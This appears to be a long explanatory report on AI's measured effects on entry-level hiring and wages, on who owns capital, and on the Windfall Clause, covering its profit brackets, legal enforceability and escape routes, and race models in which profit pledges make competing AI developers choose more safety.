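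The 19% is probably too high an estimate of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, but controlling for education halved it. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what people learn in college, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect. The gap from 2022 to 2024 was also only 2 points in a national survey, compared with 13 in the ADP data, although the two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services.

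Some critics blame interest rates, which started rising a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026) that rates affect overall employment but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Their August update controls for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the estimate hardly changes. But their measure of sensitivity mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss effects on office work.

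Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026) tested the same pattern in US government records, which cover far more employers. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. The Economic Policy Institute objects in *Class of 2026* (2026) that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed. This is good evidence of a general slowdown, but AI could have worsened it in exposed jobs.

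All of these studies compare occupations or industries, which differ in many ways besides AI. Raymond and Dillon (2026) came closer to an experiment in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, which covers 5,414 large firms that already managed their code on GitHub and could add its AI assistant, Copilot, from January 2023. Buying new software is easier when a firm's lawyers, security staff and purchasers are already reviewing its GitHub contract, and firms had set the dates of those reviews before Copilot existed. A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review.

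Firms that had been through a review hired 7.6% fewer technical workers than firms that hadn't. The review led only some firms to adopt Copilot, so the effect on those firms was larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting it cut a firm's quarterly technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones didn't change. The firms dismissed no more people than before. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but the finding that Copilot reduces hiring doesn't flatter the company.

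*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found a very different result in Denmark. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot users' earnings had risen or fallen by no more than 2% compared with those of similar people who didn't use chatbots. The 2025 version of the study had ruled out effects above 1% (FlowingData, 2025). Even daily users saw no change. Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

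Workers in the Danish survey also reported new tasks of the kind the task model predicts, such as checking AI output and deciding how colleagues may use it. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, compared with 8% elsewhere. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers, but too few switched to affect the average.

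Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) found in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* that, across 41 countries, the share of junior staff fell at foreign branches of companies that adopted AI. The share fell mainly because the branches added senior staff. Total employment may have grown slightly.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) find that AI has lowered pay, which is an unusual result. They compared 321 occupations and estimated that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in those most exposed to AI, with no effect on employment. They put the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. These findings contradict the ADP data, in which employment changed but base pay did not. Their estimate for service workers, a 24.3% decline, is so large that something other than AI is probably involved.

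### Why the studies disagree

Separating hiring from employment resolves much of the conflict. Raymond and Dillon found no change in technical headcount during the first year. The average firm in their study had about 8,000 employees, so hiring 16 fewer people a quarter reduces its workforce by 0.2%. A large fall in entry-level hiring can therefore go unnoticed in total employment figures. That may be one reason why Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in an October 2026 analysis, described in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). AI may harm people looking for a first job without harming workers who already have one, such as the Danish chatbot users.

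Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can also hide job losses. Raymond and Dillon found that early adopters had been hiring faster than other firms before Copilot existed, so a simple comparison makes AI look good for jobs. Comparing occupations can have the opposite effect and lead us to attribute to AI a downturn that would have happened anyway. Raymond and Dillon estimate that such downturns account for at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022.

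Humlum and Vestergaard track each workplace over time, which controls for permanent differences between employers, but employers still chose whether to encourage chatbots. A firm that hires fewer graduates because it expects to use AI soon also counts as a non-adopter, which makes the adopters look no worse by comparison.

The studies also cover different periods. The Danish records end in December 2024 and the Copilot data in June 2025, before most firms used agents that work alone. Only the ADP data run to mid-2026, when the gap was still widening. The Danish result is therefore strong evidence only about early chatbots.

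### Who owns the capital

In the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, the richest 1% of American households hold about half of the company shares and mutual funds that households own. The richest 10% hold nearly nine-tenths, and the poorer half hold about 1%. If $100 billion of extra profit went to American households in these proportions, the richest 1% would receive about $37,000 per household and the poorer half about $15.

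In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, 58% of families owned some shares, mostly through retirement accounts. The Distributional Financial Accounts count workplace pensions separately, and those are spread somewhat more evenly than shares. But a retirement account that holds a few thousand dollars of shares can't replace a salary. At a 5% return, it takes $1 million of capital to produce $50,000 a year.

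Ownership is just as unequal worldwide. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimates that the richest tenth of adults own 76% of all wealth and the poorest half own 2%. Someone in a poor country who loses work to an American AI system is therefore unlikely to own any part of the company that gains, and has no claim on American tax revenue.

### How much compensation workers would need

Workers can lose more from AI than it adds to total output. In the ten-task example, automation raises output by 100, but workers lose 140 and owners gain 240. Giving workers all of the extra output would still leave them 40 worse off. To make up the full loss, a revenue-sharing promise would also have to cover income that used to be paid as wages.

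The measured losses from generative AI are small so far. Even Edlich and Slok's $28 billion is less than 0.1% of US GDP, and most of the other studies find little or no loss of pay. The long fall in the labour share involves far more money. US GDP was a little over $30 trillion in 2025, so one percentage point of the labour share in the sector that the Bureau measures is worth about $230 billion a year. Raising the share from 53% back to 60% would take roughly $1.6 trillion a year, though automation caused only part of that fall.

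The evidence on hiring suggests that AI has so far done the most harm to graduates who were never hired. A scheme that pays people who lose their jobs would give these graduates nothing. They are also hard to identify, since no record shows which applicants would have found work without AI. A payment to everyone, or to everyone below a certain age or income, would avoid the need to identify them.

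None of these estimates can simply be scaled up to AI that does most work, because workers displaced by machines after 1980 could still move to other tasks, even if those paid less. The wage recovery in the example also depends on people keeping six of the ten tasks. AI that could do all ten would push the labour share towards zero, as in Growiec and colleagues' model.

Who gains and who loses could also change as AI improves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experienced workers have avoided losses because AI is better at knowledge people can write down than at knowledge they gain through practice. Better AI could remove that advantage. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) examines whether a technology that increases inequality now will still do so as it improves. In its model, the answer depends partly on whether people who are good at one task also tend to be good at the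 others, which an experiment on a single task can't measure. A fund designed around junior programmers could therefore not suit the people who need it ten years later.

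## The Windfall Clause of 2020: a rising share of profits above a fraction of world output

EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's version, shareholders keep a company's profits up to a very high ceiling, such as $1 trillion a year, and humanity as a whole receives the rest. The marginal rate above the ceiling is 100%, so a company that reached it would gain nothing by earning more. In their 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues turned the idea into a contract and replaced the ceiling with rates that rise in steps. They offered these rates as an illustration and expected a final version to look quite different.

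### The function

O'Keefe and colleagues start from six requirements for the formula, which they call the windfall function. Anyone should be able to check what a company owes. The amount should depend on the size of the world economy and should be large enough to make a real difference to the harms that AI causes. A company should pay a little before it becomes enormously rich, should always keep more when it earns more, and should stay competitive with rivals that haven't signed. The function they propose has four brackets:

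| Yearly profit before tax, as a share of world output | Share paid on the profit within that bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company's profits equal 2% of world output. It pays nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% on the next 0.9%, and 20% on the remaining 1%:

payment = (0% × 0.1) + (1% × 0.9) + (20% × 1) = 0.209% of world output

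That is a little over a tenth of the company's profits. The report's other example, in 2010 dollars, is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when an OECD forecast puts world output at $268 trillion. The company pays nothing on its first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the last $2.3 trillion, for a total of $488 billion, or 9.8% of its profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues chose rates that companies would find familiar. Large American companies typically give about 1% of their pre-tax earnings to charity, and the 20% rate is just below the US corporate tax rate of 21%. O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any company reaching the top bracket. At a profit margin of 20%, a company would need sales equal to half of world output to reach it.

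Because the brackets are tied to world output, a company owes less on the same profits when the world economy is larger. The 2060 example uses an OECD forecast that, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge, makes no special allowance for transformative AI. If AI doubled world output to $536 trillion and the company still earned $5 trillion, its profits would fall just short of the 20% bracket, and it would owe $45 billion instead of $488 billion. The lower payment makes sense if the aim is to limit how much of the world's income one company controls, but less sense if the aim is to replace lost wages, since a worker who loses a $40,000 salary doesn't need less money because the world has become richer.

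### What companies would owe today

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their report, the oil producer Saudi Aramco was the only company above the first threshold. It earned about $111 billion in 2018, or 0.129% of world output, and would have owed roughly $250 million. Apple came second with $59.5 billion. Both figures are after tax. The function applies to profits before tax, but Apple is below the threshold by either measure.

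Valenti (2026), in *The Intelligence Dividend*, puts world output at roughly $110 trillion, which makes the first threshold $110 billion. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, earned more than half of that in the quarter to 25 October 2026, when its profit after tax was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) gives its operating income, which is usually close to profit before tax, as $77.5 billion, which would come to $310 billion over four such quarters.

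Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft had already passed $110 billion in their 2025 financial years, going by the pre-tax profits in their annual reports.

| Company | Yearly profit before tax | Share of world output | Payment under the 2020 function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, at its August–October 2026 rate | $310 billion (operating income) | 0.28% | $2.0 billion |
| Alphabet, 2025 | $159 billion | 0.14% | $490 million |
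| Apple, year to September 2025 | $133 billion | 0.12% | $230 million |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | $124 billion | 0.11% | $140 million |

These amounts depend slightly on the estimate of world output. If world output were $125 trillion, Microsoft's profits would be just below the threshold and Nvidia would owe about $1.9 billion.

The four companies together would pay less than $3 billion a year, about a tenth of the $28 billion in pay that Edlich and Slok estimate AI has already cost American workers. Their estimate is unusually high. O'Keefe and colleagues intended payments at this level only as practice. Much larger payments begin when a company's profits exceed 1% of world output, or $1.1 trillion, and Nvidia's profits would have to be three and a half times as large to reach that threshold.

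O'Keefe and colleagues want signatures from firms that build or use AI systems capable of producing a windfall, but Nvidia earns most of its money by selling chips to those firms. If only AI developers signed the clause, it would miss Nvidia's payment, the largest in the table.

### Resetting the thresholds

One objection is that the thresholds are arbitrary. Nothing in economics singles out 1% of world output as the point where a profit becomes a windfall, and O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They suggest later versions could move the thresholds, change the number of brackets or let the rate rise smoothly.

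Jason Valenti, a product manager in Pennsylvania, proposed a version of the clause in July 2026. A company would pay 1% of its profits above 0.25% of world output, 10% of those above 0.5%, and 25% of those above 1%. The money would go into a permanent fund that pays every citizen an equal dividend. A small fee on the electricity that data centres use would also feed the fund. In a forum post, Valenti says he is "genuinely unsure" about the numbers and asks readers to criticise them.

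| Yearly profit of one company | Share of world output | 2020 function | Valenti's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| $310 billion | 0.28% | $2.0 billion | $0.35 billion |
| $550 billion | 0.5% | $4.4 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $1.1 trillion | 1% | $9.9 billion | $58 billion |
| $2.2 trillion | 2% | $230 billion | $333 billion |
| $11 trillion | 10% | $1,990 billion | $2,530 billion |

Valenti's version collects less than the 2020 function until a company earns about $570 billion a year, and more above that. The difference is greatest around 1% of world output, where Valenti's version collects nearly six times as much. That seems an improvement, because a company earning $1.1 trillion could afford much more than the 0.9% of its profits that the 2020 function takes. In exchange, Valenti's version gives up some of the early practice payments.

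Valenti also writes that no company is near the first threshold of $275 billion, that the most profitable firms earn roughly $100 billion a year, and that crossing the threshold would itself show that transformative AI had arrived. Nvidia's results contradict all three claims. Its operating income is running above $275 billion a year, yet people still do most of the world's work. Nvidia earns this money because other companies are spending heavily on data centres, and they might do so even if AI turned out to be a disappointment. Crossing a profit threshold therefore shows that a company is very profitable, but not how much AI has changed the economy.

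A bigger problem is that both versions apply their thresholds to each company separately. Suppose AI companies' combined profits equal 10% of world output. The 2020 function collects 1.81% of world output if one company earns all those profits, but 0.09% if ten companies split them equally. The owners' total wealth and the displaced workers' losses are the same in both cases. Valenti's lower thresholds narrow the gap, with one company paying 2.3% of world output and ten companies paying 0.53% in total.

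O'Keefe and colleagues designed the function for a world in which one or a few firms dominate. A clause could instead be based on the combined profits of all the companies that sign it, with the total payment divided among them. Each company's payment would then depend partly on its rivals' profits, which might make companies less willing to sign.

### Other ways to write the promise

Besides a charge on market value instead of profit, O'Keefe and colleagues consider a promise of shares. The company gives a nonprofit a contingent convertible bond, which turns into shares only if a stated event happens, in this case windfall profits. If a company has 90 million shares and the bond converts into 10 million new ones, the nonprofit then owns a tenth of the company and receives a tenth of any dividends from then on. The existing shareholders bear the cost because each of their shares is now a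 smaller part of the company. The company doesn't have to find any cash, but the nonprofit has to wait for dividends or sell its shares to get money.

Another variant caps the profit on each share and sends dividends beyond a fixed total to the public. OpenAI used such a cap for its early investors. A cap more directly targets the few people a windfall would make extremely rich, whereas a charge on company profits also falls on pension savers who own a few shares. But a cap would create a class of shareholders who can never receive another dividend, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect legal complications.

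*The Windfall Clause* also discusses setting a company's rates according to its prospects when it signs. A company with a good chance of a windfall could promise a smaller share, since the same percentage costs it more in expectation. This would make it easier to recruit the leading companies, but the companies most likely to become extremely rich would owe the smallest share.

Taxes complicate every variant. If the company can deduct its payment from taxable profit, it keeps $63.20 of an extra $100 of profit in the 20% bracket after a 21% tax. If it can't, it keeps $59. In the shorter version of their paper, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the clause could excuse a company from paying if the combined burden of taxes and the clause became too heavy. The longer report would let an independent body decide whether a new tax was fair and global enough to replace the clause. Companies would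 then have a reason to favor a weak tax if it freed them from a strong promise, so the choice of who sat on that body would matter a great deal.

### Whether directors may sign

Directors have a duty to act in their company's interests, and giving away hundreds of billions of dollars looks like a breach of it. O'Keefe and colleagues examine the question mainly under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts usually defer to directors who make an informed decision in good faith. For donations, the courts also ask whether the amount is reasonable, using as a guide the limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, which is 10% of taxable income.

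The courts have been lenient in practice. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, shareholders objected to a company's gifts to a museum. One side valued the gifts at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court approved a settlement that included the gifts without deciding which figure was right. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporate donation.

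"The Windfall Clause" argues mainly that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the company signs, as with Zuckerberg's stock options. In the 2060 example, that cost is tiny because the windfall is unlikely and 41 years away.

Both reasons weaken as a windfall gets closer. The report says that signing would not breach directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent". The promise also stops being a negligible gift, because it costs about $940 billion if there is a 50% chance of the same windfall in ten years.

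A promise that costs a lot in dollars can still be legally defensible if it takes a modest share of what the company expects to earn. At a discount rate of 10%, those future profits are worth about $9.6 trillion before tax. The promise takes only about a tenth of them, close to the limit that Delaware courts use as a guide. Under the 2020 function, payments exceed 10% of profits only once profits pass 1.9% of world output. Directors would therefore have to argue that a tenth of profits is a reasonable price for public goodwill and a lower risk of expropriation. That is harder than arguing that the promise costs almost nothing, and no court has ruled on anything like it.

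Investors' expectations in 2026 make the promise look much cheaper. Peterson's estimates imply that OpenAI and Anthropic would together need at most $700 billion a year, after costs, taxes and investment, to justify their spring valuations. Even if each company earned $700 billion before tax, its profits would be below 1% of today's world output, and it would owe less than 1% of them. So directors can still honestly say that the clause is cheap if they expect roughly what their investors expect, but not if they privately expect trillions in profits. Even then, they might have more freedom than directors elsewhere, because OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose.

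If directors respect their duties, a company that thinks a windfall is near should be less willing to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that signing is slight evidence that a company does not expect a windfall soon. The companies that sign may therefore be the least likely to have to pay.

Early signing also offers some legal protection. Shareholders generally have about three years from signing, not from the first payment, to challenge such a contract. A court would also hesitate to block payments to a distributor that had done nothing wrong. A company that signed in 2026 and became enormously profitable in 2032 would probably have little to fear from its shareholders. By then, the greater danger would be that the company itself wanted to get out of the contract.

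### Ways out of the promise

O'Keefe and colleagues consider several ways a company could avoid paying. Besides moving profits to a subsidiary, it might pay the money out as dividends first, but American law requires a company to allow for its debts before paying dividends. It might also sell its AI to a company that hasn't signed. They answer that the sale price would count as profit. If the AI is worth $3 trillion and the buyer pays that much, the seller owes its share of the sale price instead.

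This answer assumes that the buyer pays the full value in a way that shows up in the seller's profits. John Bridge, a law student when he wrote *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, describes a sale where this assumption fails. Suppose the main shareholder of company A privately believes that one of the company's divisions is about to produce a windfall. Company B, which hasn't signed the clause, buys the division for the modest price outsiders think it is worth. B pays in its own shares, and A distributes them to its shareholders. When the windfall arrives, A's shareholders receive their part of it through B, and B owes nothing.

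Whoever was due to receive the windfall could sue, but Bridge doubts that English courts would award them much. Damages for a broken contract are meant to put the victim in the position they would have been in had the contract been kept. The court estimates the chance that the victim would have made the lost gain, but awards nothing if it regards that chance as "remote speculation". A judge might well take that view of a claim that a division will soon earn 1% of world output.

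The alternative is an order for specific performance, which forces a company to do what it promised. English courts rarely grant one when money would be an adequate remedy, and they won't grant one that harms a buyer who acted in good faith, so the recipient would have to show that company B knew what was going on.

If remedies are weak, a company can profit by breaking its promise. Suppose keeping the promise would cost $200 billion, while breaking it early would mean $1 billion in legal fees and a 25% chance that a court awards the full amount. The expected cost of breaking it is $51 billion, which saves the company $149 billion on average. Bridge's reasoning leaves out reputational damage, which might be serious for a company that relies on public trust but would probably be less than $149 billion.

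Bridge's objection is strongest before the windfall arrives. Once a company has earned the profits and missed a payment, a judge can work out the amount owed from the company's accounts, without forecasting anything. Bridge accepts that courts would probably not be sceptical in that case. The clause therefore needs the most protection in the years just before a windfall, when only insiders can see it coming.

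Bridge suggests several protections. A panel of experts could set the damages instead of a judge, though the company would try to fill the panel with sceptics. The contract could state that both sides consider a windfall realistic, but a court might treat the resulting damages as an unlawful penalty. A promise of shares is more secure, because English courts regard some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to hand those over. A publicly listed company would have to create a special class of shares, since anyone can buy its ordinary ones.

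The choice of law also matters. American contract law includes a general duty to perform a contract in good faith, which would help against a sale designed to defeat the clause. In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, Bridge explains that English courts have usually resisted such a duty, even when the parties wrote it into the contract. He recommends specific prohibitions as a backstop. For example, the company could promise to give notice before transferring its AI to anyone in exchange for shares, so that whoever received the notice would have time to ask a court to stop the deal.

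Bridge also sees a small risk under competition law if many AI companies sign and publicly urge their rivals to follow. The British regulator could treat this as coordination between competitors, which would make the contracts void. He therefore advises companies not to publicise the clause loudly. Following this advice would cost them much of the goodwill that O'Keefe and colleagues give as a reason to sign.

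An extremely rich company might be able to use its wealth to escape even a carefully written contract. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike made this argument in 2020, and O'Keefe later published it as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. Leike imagines a company with annual profits of $11 trillion that could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the contract. If its opponents had spent $10 million on drafting the contract, the company could outspend them by a million to one. Leike found no clear example of a legal case in which one side outspent the other by much more than a thousand to one.

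Leike calls these numbers made up, and they are too high for the 2020 function. A company would never rationally spend more on escaping the clause than it owes, which is about $2 trillion a year on profits of $11 trillion. It could still outspend a $10 million drafting budget by 200,000 to one. A commenter on the post replies that legal spending has diminishing returns, because the outcome eventually depends on the judge and the evidence. This is a good reply to the ratio, but a company with $2 trillion at stake could also spend money on changing the law. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about bribery and threats. They suggest having the company pay the distributor's legal fees and give the distributor access to any AI that would help in court, though a company trying to break its main promise might break these promises too.

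### Investors and rivals

A promise to give away profits could make investors less willing to fund AI. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the clause takes money only in outcomes so unlikely that they hardly affect a company's value today. This argument was reasonable in 2020 but is less convincing for a company whose investors are betting on enormous success. Even for such a company, Peterson's figures suggest that the clause would take little. Profits large enough to justify spring 2026 valuations fall in the 1% bracket. The clause would matter to an investor only if most of the company's value came from the small chance of profits far above that level.

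Suppose half of a company's value comes from outcomes like the $5 trillion example, in which the clause takes 9.8% of profits. Signing would then lower the company's value by about 5%. That probably wouldn't stop investors from funding a promising company, but it could lead them to choose an otherwise identical rival that hasn't signed. This effect on competition between developers could also matter for safety.

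O'Keefe and colleagues propose to deal with this by paying in shares. A company that needs more money could sell new investors preferred shares, which have a claim on profits ahead of the public's shares, so the new investors would lose nothing to the clause. But each round of funding puts more claims ahead of the public's, and AI companies have needed a lot of funding.

O'Keefe and colleagues also say that somewhat weaker incentives to innovate could be acceptable, because companies don't bear all the harm their AI may cause and governments have already paid for much of the basic research.

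### Who would receive the money

The 2020 report doesn't settle who should receive the money, but it describes three possibilities. In one, a panel of experts gives grants to the projects that do the most for human welfare. In another, everyone alive is an equal beneficiary of a trust. In the third, the money goes to teams that use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. To win companies over, O'Keefe and colleagues would consider giving them some influence over the spending.

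That concession is risky. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that the clause would mainly benefit the managers of AI companies. Profits normally belong to shareholders, who can spend them as they like. If managers instead direct a tenth of the profits to causes they favour, they gain power at the shareholders' expense. An independent distributor would address much of this objection if the company couldn't choose who ran it.

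The amount each person receives depends as much on the number of recipients as on the rates. If ten billion people shared the $488 billion in the 2060 example equally, each would receive about $49 a year. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that equal payments would be the best use of the money, because some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash.

Valenti's dividend looks far more generous because it would begin in the United States and go to American citizens. A company that earned $1.5 trillion in a year would pay about $158 billion, or about $460 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. An equal payment to everyone in the world would be about $19. The call-centre worker in Manila would get nothing from the American version, even if the company earned part of its profit by replacing them.

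## How large a pledge would make competing developers safer

A windfall clause could improve safety before it pays out any money. If developers neglect safety because they have so much to lose if a competitor wins the race, a pledge to give away part of the prize reduces that loss. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, calculate how large the pledge would have to be. They judge it by its effect on safety, not by how much money it raises.

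### The race without a pledge

Bova and colleagues build on the model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, its speed without precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

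A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Enmity can be high because teams dislike each other or just because the winner takes the whole market.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a margin Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The leader chooses the highest safety at which overtaking doesn't pay:

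leader's safety = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With a margin of 0.3 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.375, so the chance of disaster is 62.5%. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to 0.075, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win is also worth 0.075 to it.

### What the pledge changes

Under the clause, the winner gives a share τ of the prize to good causes. Firms value a donated dollar at 1 − e_wc of a dollar they keep. If e_wc is 0, they value both equally, and if it is 1, they see no value in the donation. Bova and colleagues assume that winners and losers value the donations equally. The pledge then has two effects:

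- It multiplies the value of the prize by 1 − τ × e_wc.
- It multiplies enmity by (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ × e_wc).

The lower enmity changes how the teams race because the second team now has less to gain from overtaking. The smaller prize scales every payoff by the same factor, so it doesn't affect how they race.

Suppose the pledge is 50% and e_wc is 0.4. The value of the prize falls to 0.8, and enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The leader can now choose a safety level of 0.6 (0.3 ÷ 0.5), which raises its payoff from 0.375 to 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6). The second team's payoff rises from 0.075 to 0.24. Both teams are better off because the chance of disaster has fallen to 40%.

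| Share pledged | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Second team's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.384 | 0.096 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 73.5% | 1 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A pledge of 73.5% is the smallest that makes the leader fully safe, and it is also the leader's favourite. Beyond that point, the leader gives away more without becoming any safer. If s₀ is the leader's safety without a clause, the smallest sufficient pledge is:

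τ = (1 − s₀) ÷ (1 − e_wc × s₀)

The leader must pledge more when the race is closer. With the same enmity and view of donations, it must pledge 92% if its margin is 0.1, but 36% if its margin is 0.6.

Under the 2020 brackets, a company earning 2% of world output would pay only about a tenth of its profits. In the example, a pledge of that size raises safety only from 0.375 to 0.40. O'Keefe and colleagues kept their rates moderate so that companies would sign, but such a small pledge also does little to change how companies race.

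### When the leader would refuse

Now suppose the leader's margin is 0.7. Without a clause, its safety and payoff are both 0.875. The 50% pledge would make it fully safe but reduce its payoff to 0.8, so it would refuse. It would accept a 19% pledge, which is enough for full safety and leaves it with a payoff of 0.92. If its margin were 0.8 or more, it would already be fully safe and would gain nothing from a pledge.

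A leader may also refuse because it cares little about the causes. With the original margin of 0.3 but an e_wc of 0.7, a 50% pledge reduces the leader's payoff from 0.375 to 0.32. But it would accept an 85% pledge, because full safety is worth the larger sacrifice. Once e_wc exceeds 0.73, the leader refuses every pledge.

These payoffs include the satisfaction that firms get from donating. In the first example, the leader's payoff of 0.48 is 0.30 from money it keeps and 0.18 from money it gives away. Without the clause, it expects 0.375, all from money it keeps. In this model, every pledge reduces the money a company expects to keep, however much safer the race becomes. The clause is therefore hard to justify to shareholders who care only about their return from that company, though shareholders with other investments might support it if a disaster would ruin those too.

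### Signing early, late and together

Firms that sign before they know who is ahead might turn out to be evenly matched, so only a pledge of the entire prize guarantees full safety. Firms may still agree to it. In the main example from Bova and colleagues, two firms have enmity of 0.5 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. Each expects a payoff of 0.58 without a clause, so it would pledge everything as long as e_wc is below 0.42. With five firms the limit rises to 0.67, because a more crowded race is more dangerous and each firm is less likely to win.

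Bova and colleagues conclude that firms are most willing to sign when the race is most dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms in their model race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Commitment devices can sometimes help.

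Once firms know their positions, a smaller pledge is often enough, but early signers can still have reason to back out of the pledge they made. Bova and colleagues argue that they wouldn't, but their own example shows otherwise. If e_wc is 0.4, a leader that has pledged everything gets 0.6, and it would do better with no clause whenever its margin is above 0.3, which happens 72% of the time. A leader that isn't yet fully safe might accept some smaller pledge without wanting to keep the one it signed, so the early clause still has to be hard to escape.

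Safety benefits every firm, including those that don't make the pledge, so each would prefer the others to make it. Bova and colleagues propose an assurance contract, which takes effect only when all competitors have signed. No firm then risks being the only one to give money away, but any firm can block the pledge by refusing to sign.

This condition may be stricter than necessary. If only the leader in the first example signed the 50% pledge, by the same reasoning the safety level would be 0.5 and the payoff 0.40, still slightly better than with no clause. But firms that sign early don't know which of them will lead.

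### One winner, a shared disaster and kept promises

The AI industry may not have a single winner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that all keep some value if they avoid catastrophe and compete for a further prize that goes to the commercial leader. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. When the prize is half of the industry's value, the labs finish the last stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. When the prize is a quarter of the value, they take about 29 months and the chance falls to 48.7%.

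On Gan's figures, a pledge would have to take two-thirds of the prize to achieve this if the labs did not value the donations. A common limit on research would do far more, cutting the risk to 6%. If only one lab slowed to that pace, the others would slow only partly, and the industry would get 27% of the benefit. The 75% is an assumption, so these results are better evidence about which policies work best than about the actual danger. A pledge also leaves one cause of racing in place, since each lab still ignores most of the risk it imposes on the others.

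Firms might hold back without sharing any gains. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits continuously and can change speed at any time. They race if the risk of disaster is low, but if it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader can wait for safety research to catch up. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress.

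Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only make them choose a lower one. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other, which gives them a reason to keep their restraint visible.

Bova and colleagues also assume that a disaster destroys the prize for every firm, as a total ban on the technology would. If most of the harm fell on outsiders, firms would have less reason to be careful and less to gain from a clause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that even a disaster that hurts every firm may not restrain them. In its model, a company suffers the same harm whether it deploys first or its rival does, so the harm drops out of the decision. Making the disaster worse doesn't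 delay deployment. The remedy is to guarantee the second company a share of the prize:

share = (1 − p) × D ÷ (I + 2 × (1 − p) × D)

Here p is the chance that the AI is safe, D is what a disaster costs each company, and I is the cost of deployment. If deployment costs $1 trillion and there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each company $10 trillion, the second company must receive a third of the prize. If the disaster costs each company $100 trillion instead, the required share rises to 48%, but it never exceeds half.

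The two models disagree because they treat risk differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a team that is behind can win only by being less careful than the leader, so overtaking makes a disaster more likely. In *Strategic Preemption*, the risk depends on how long safety research has lasted, and at any moment it is the same whoever deploys. The race model fits a company that has to skip tests to catch up, while *Strategic Preemption* fits two companies with equally good systems and safety research.

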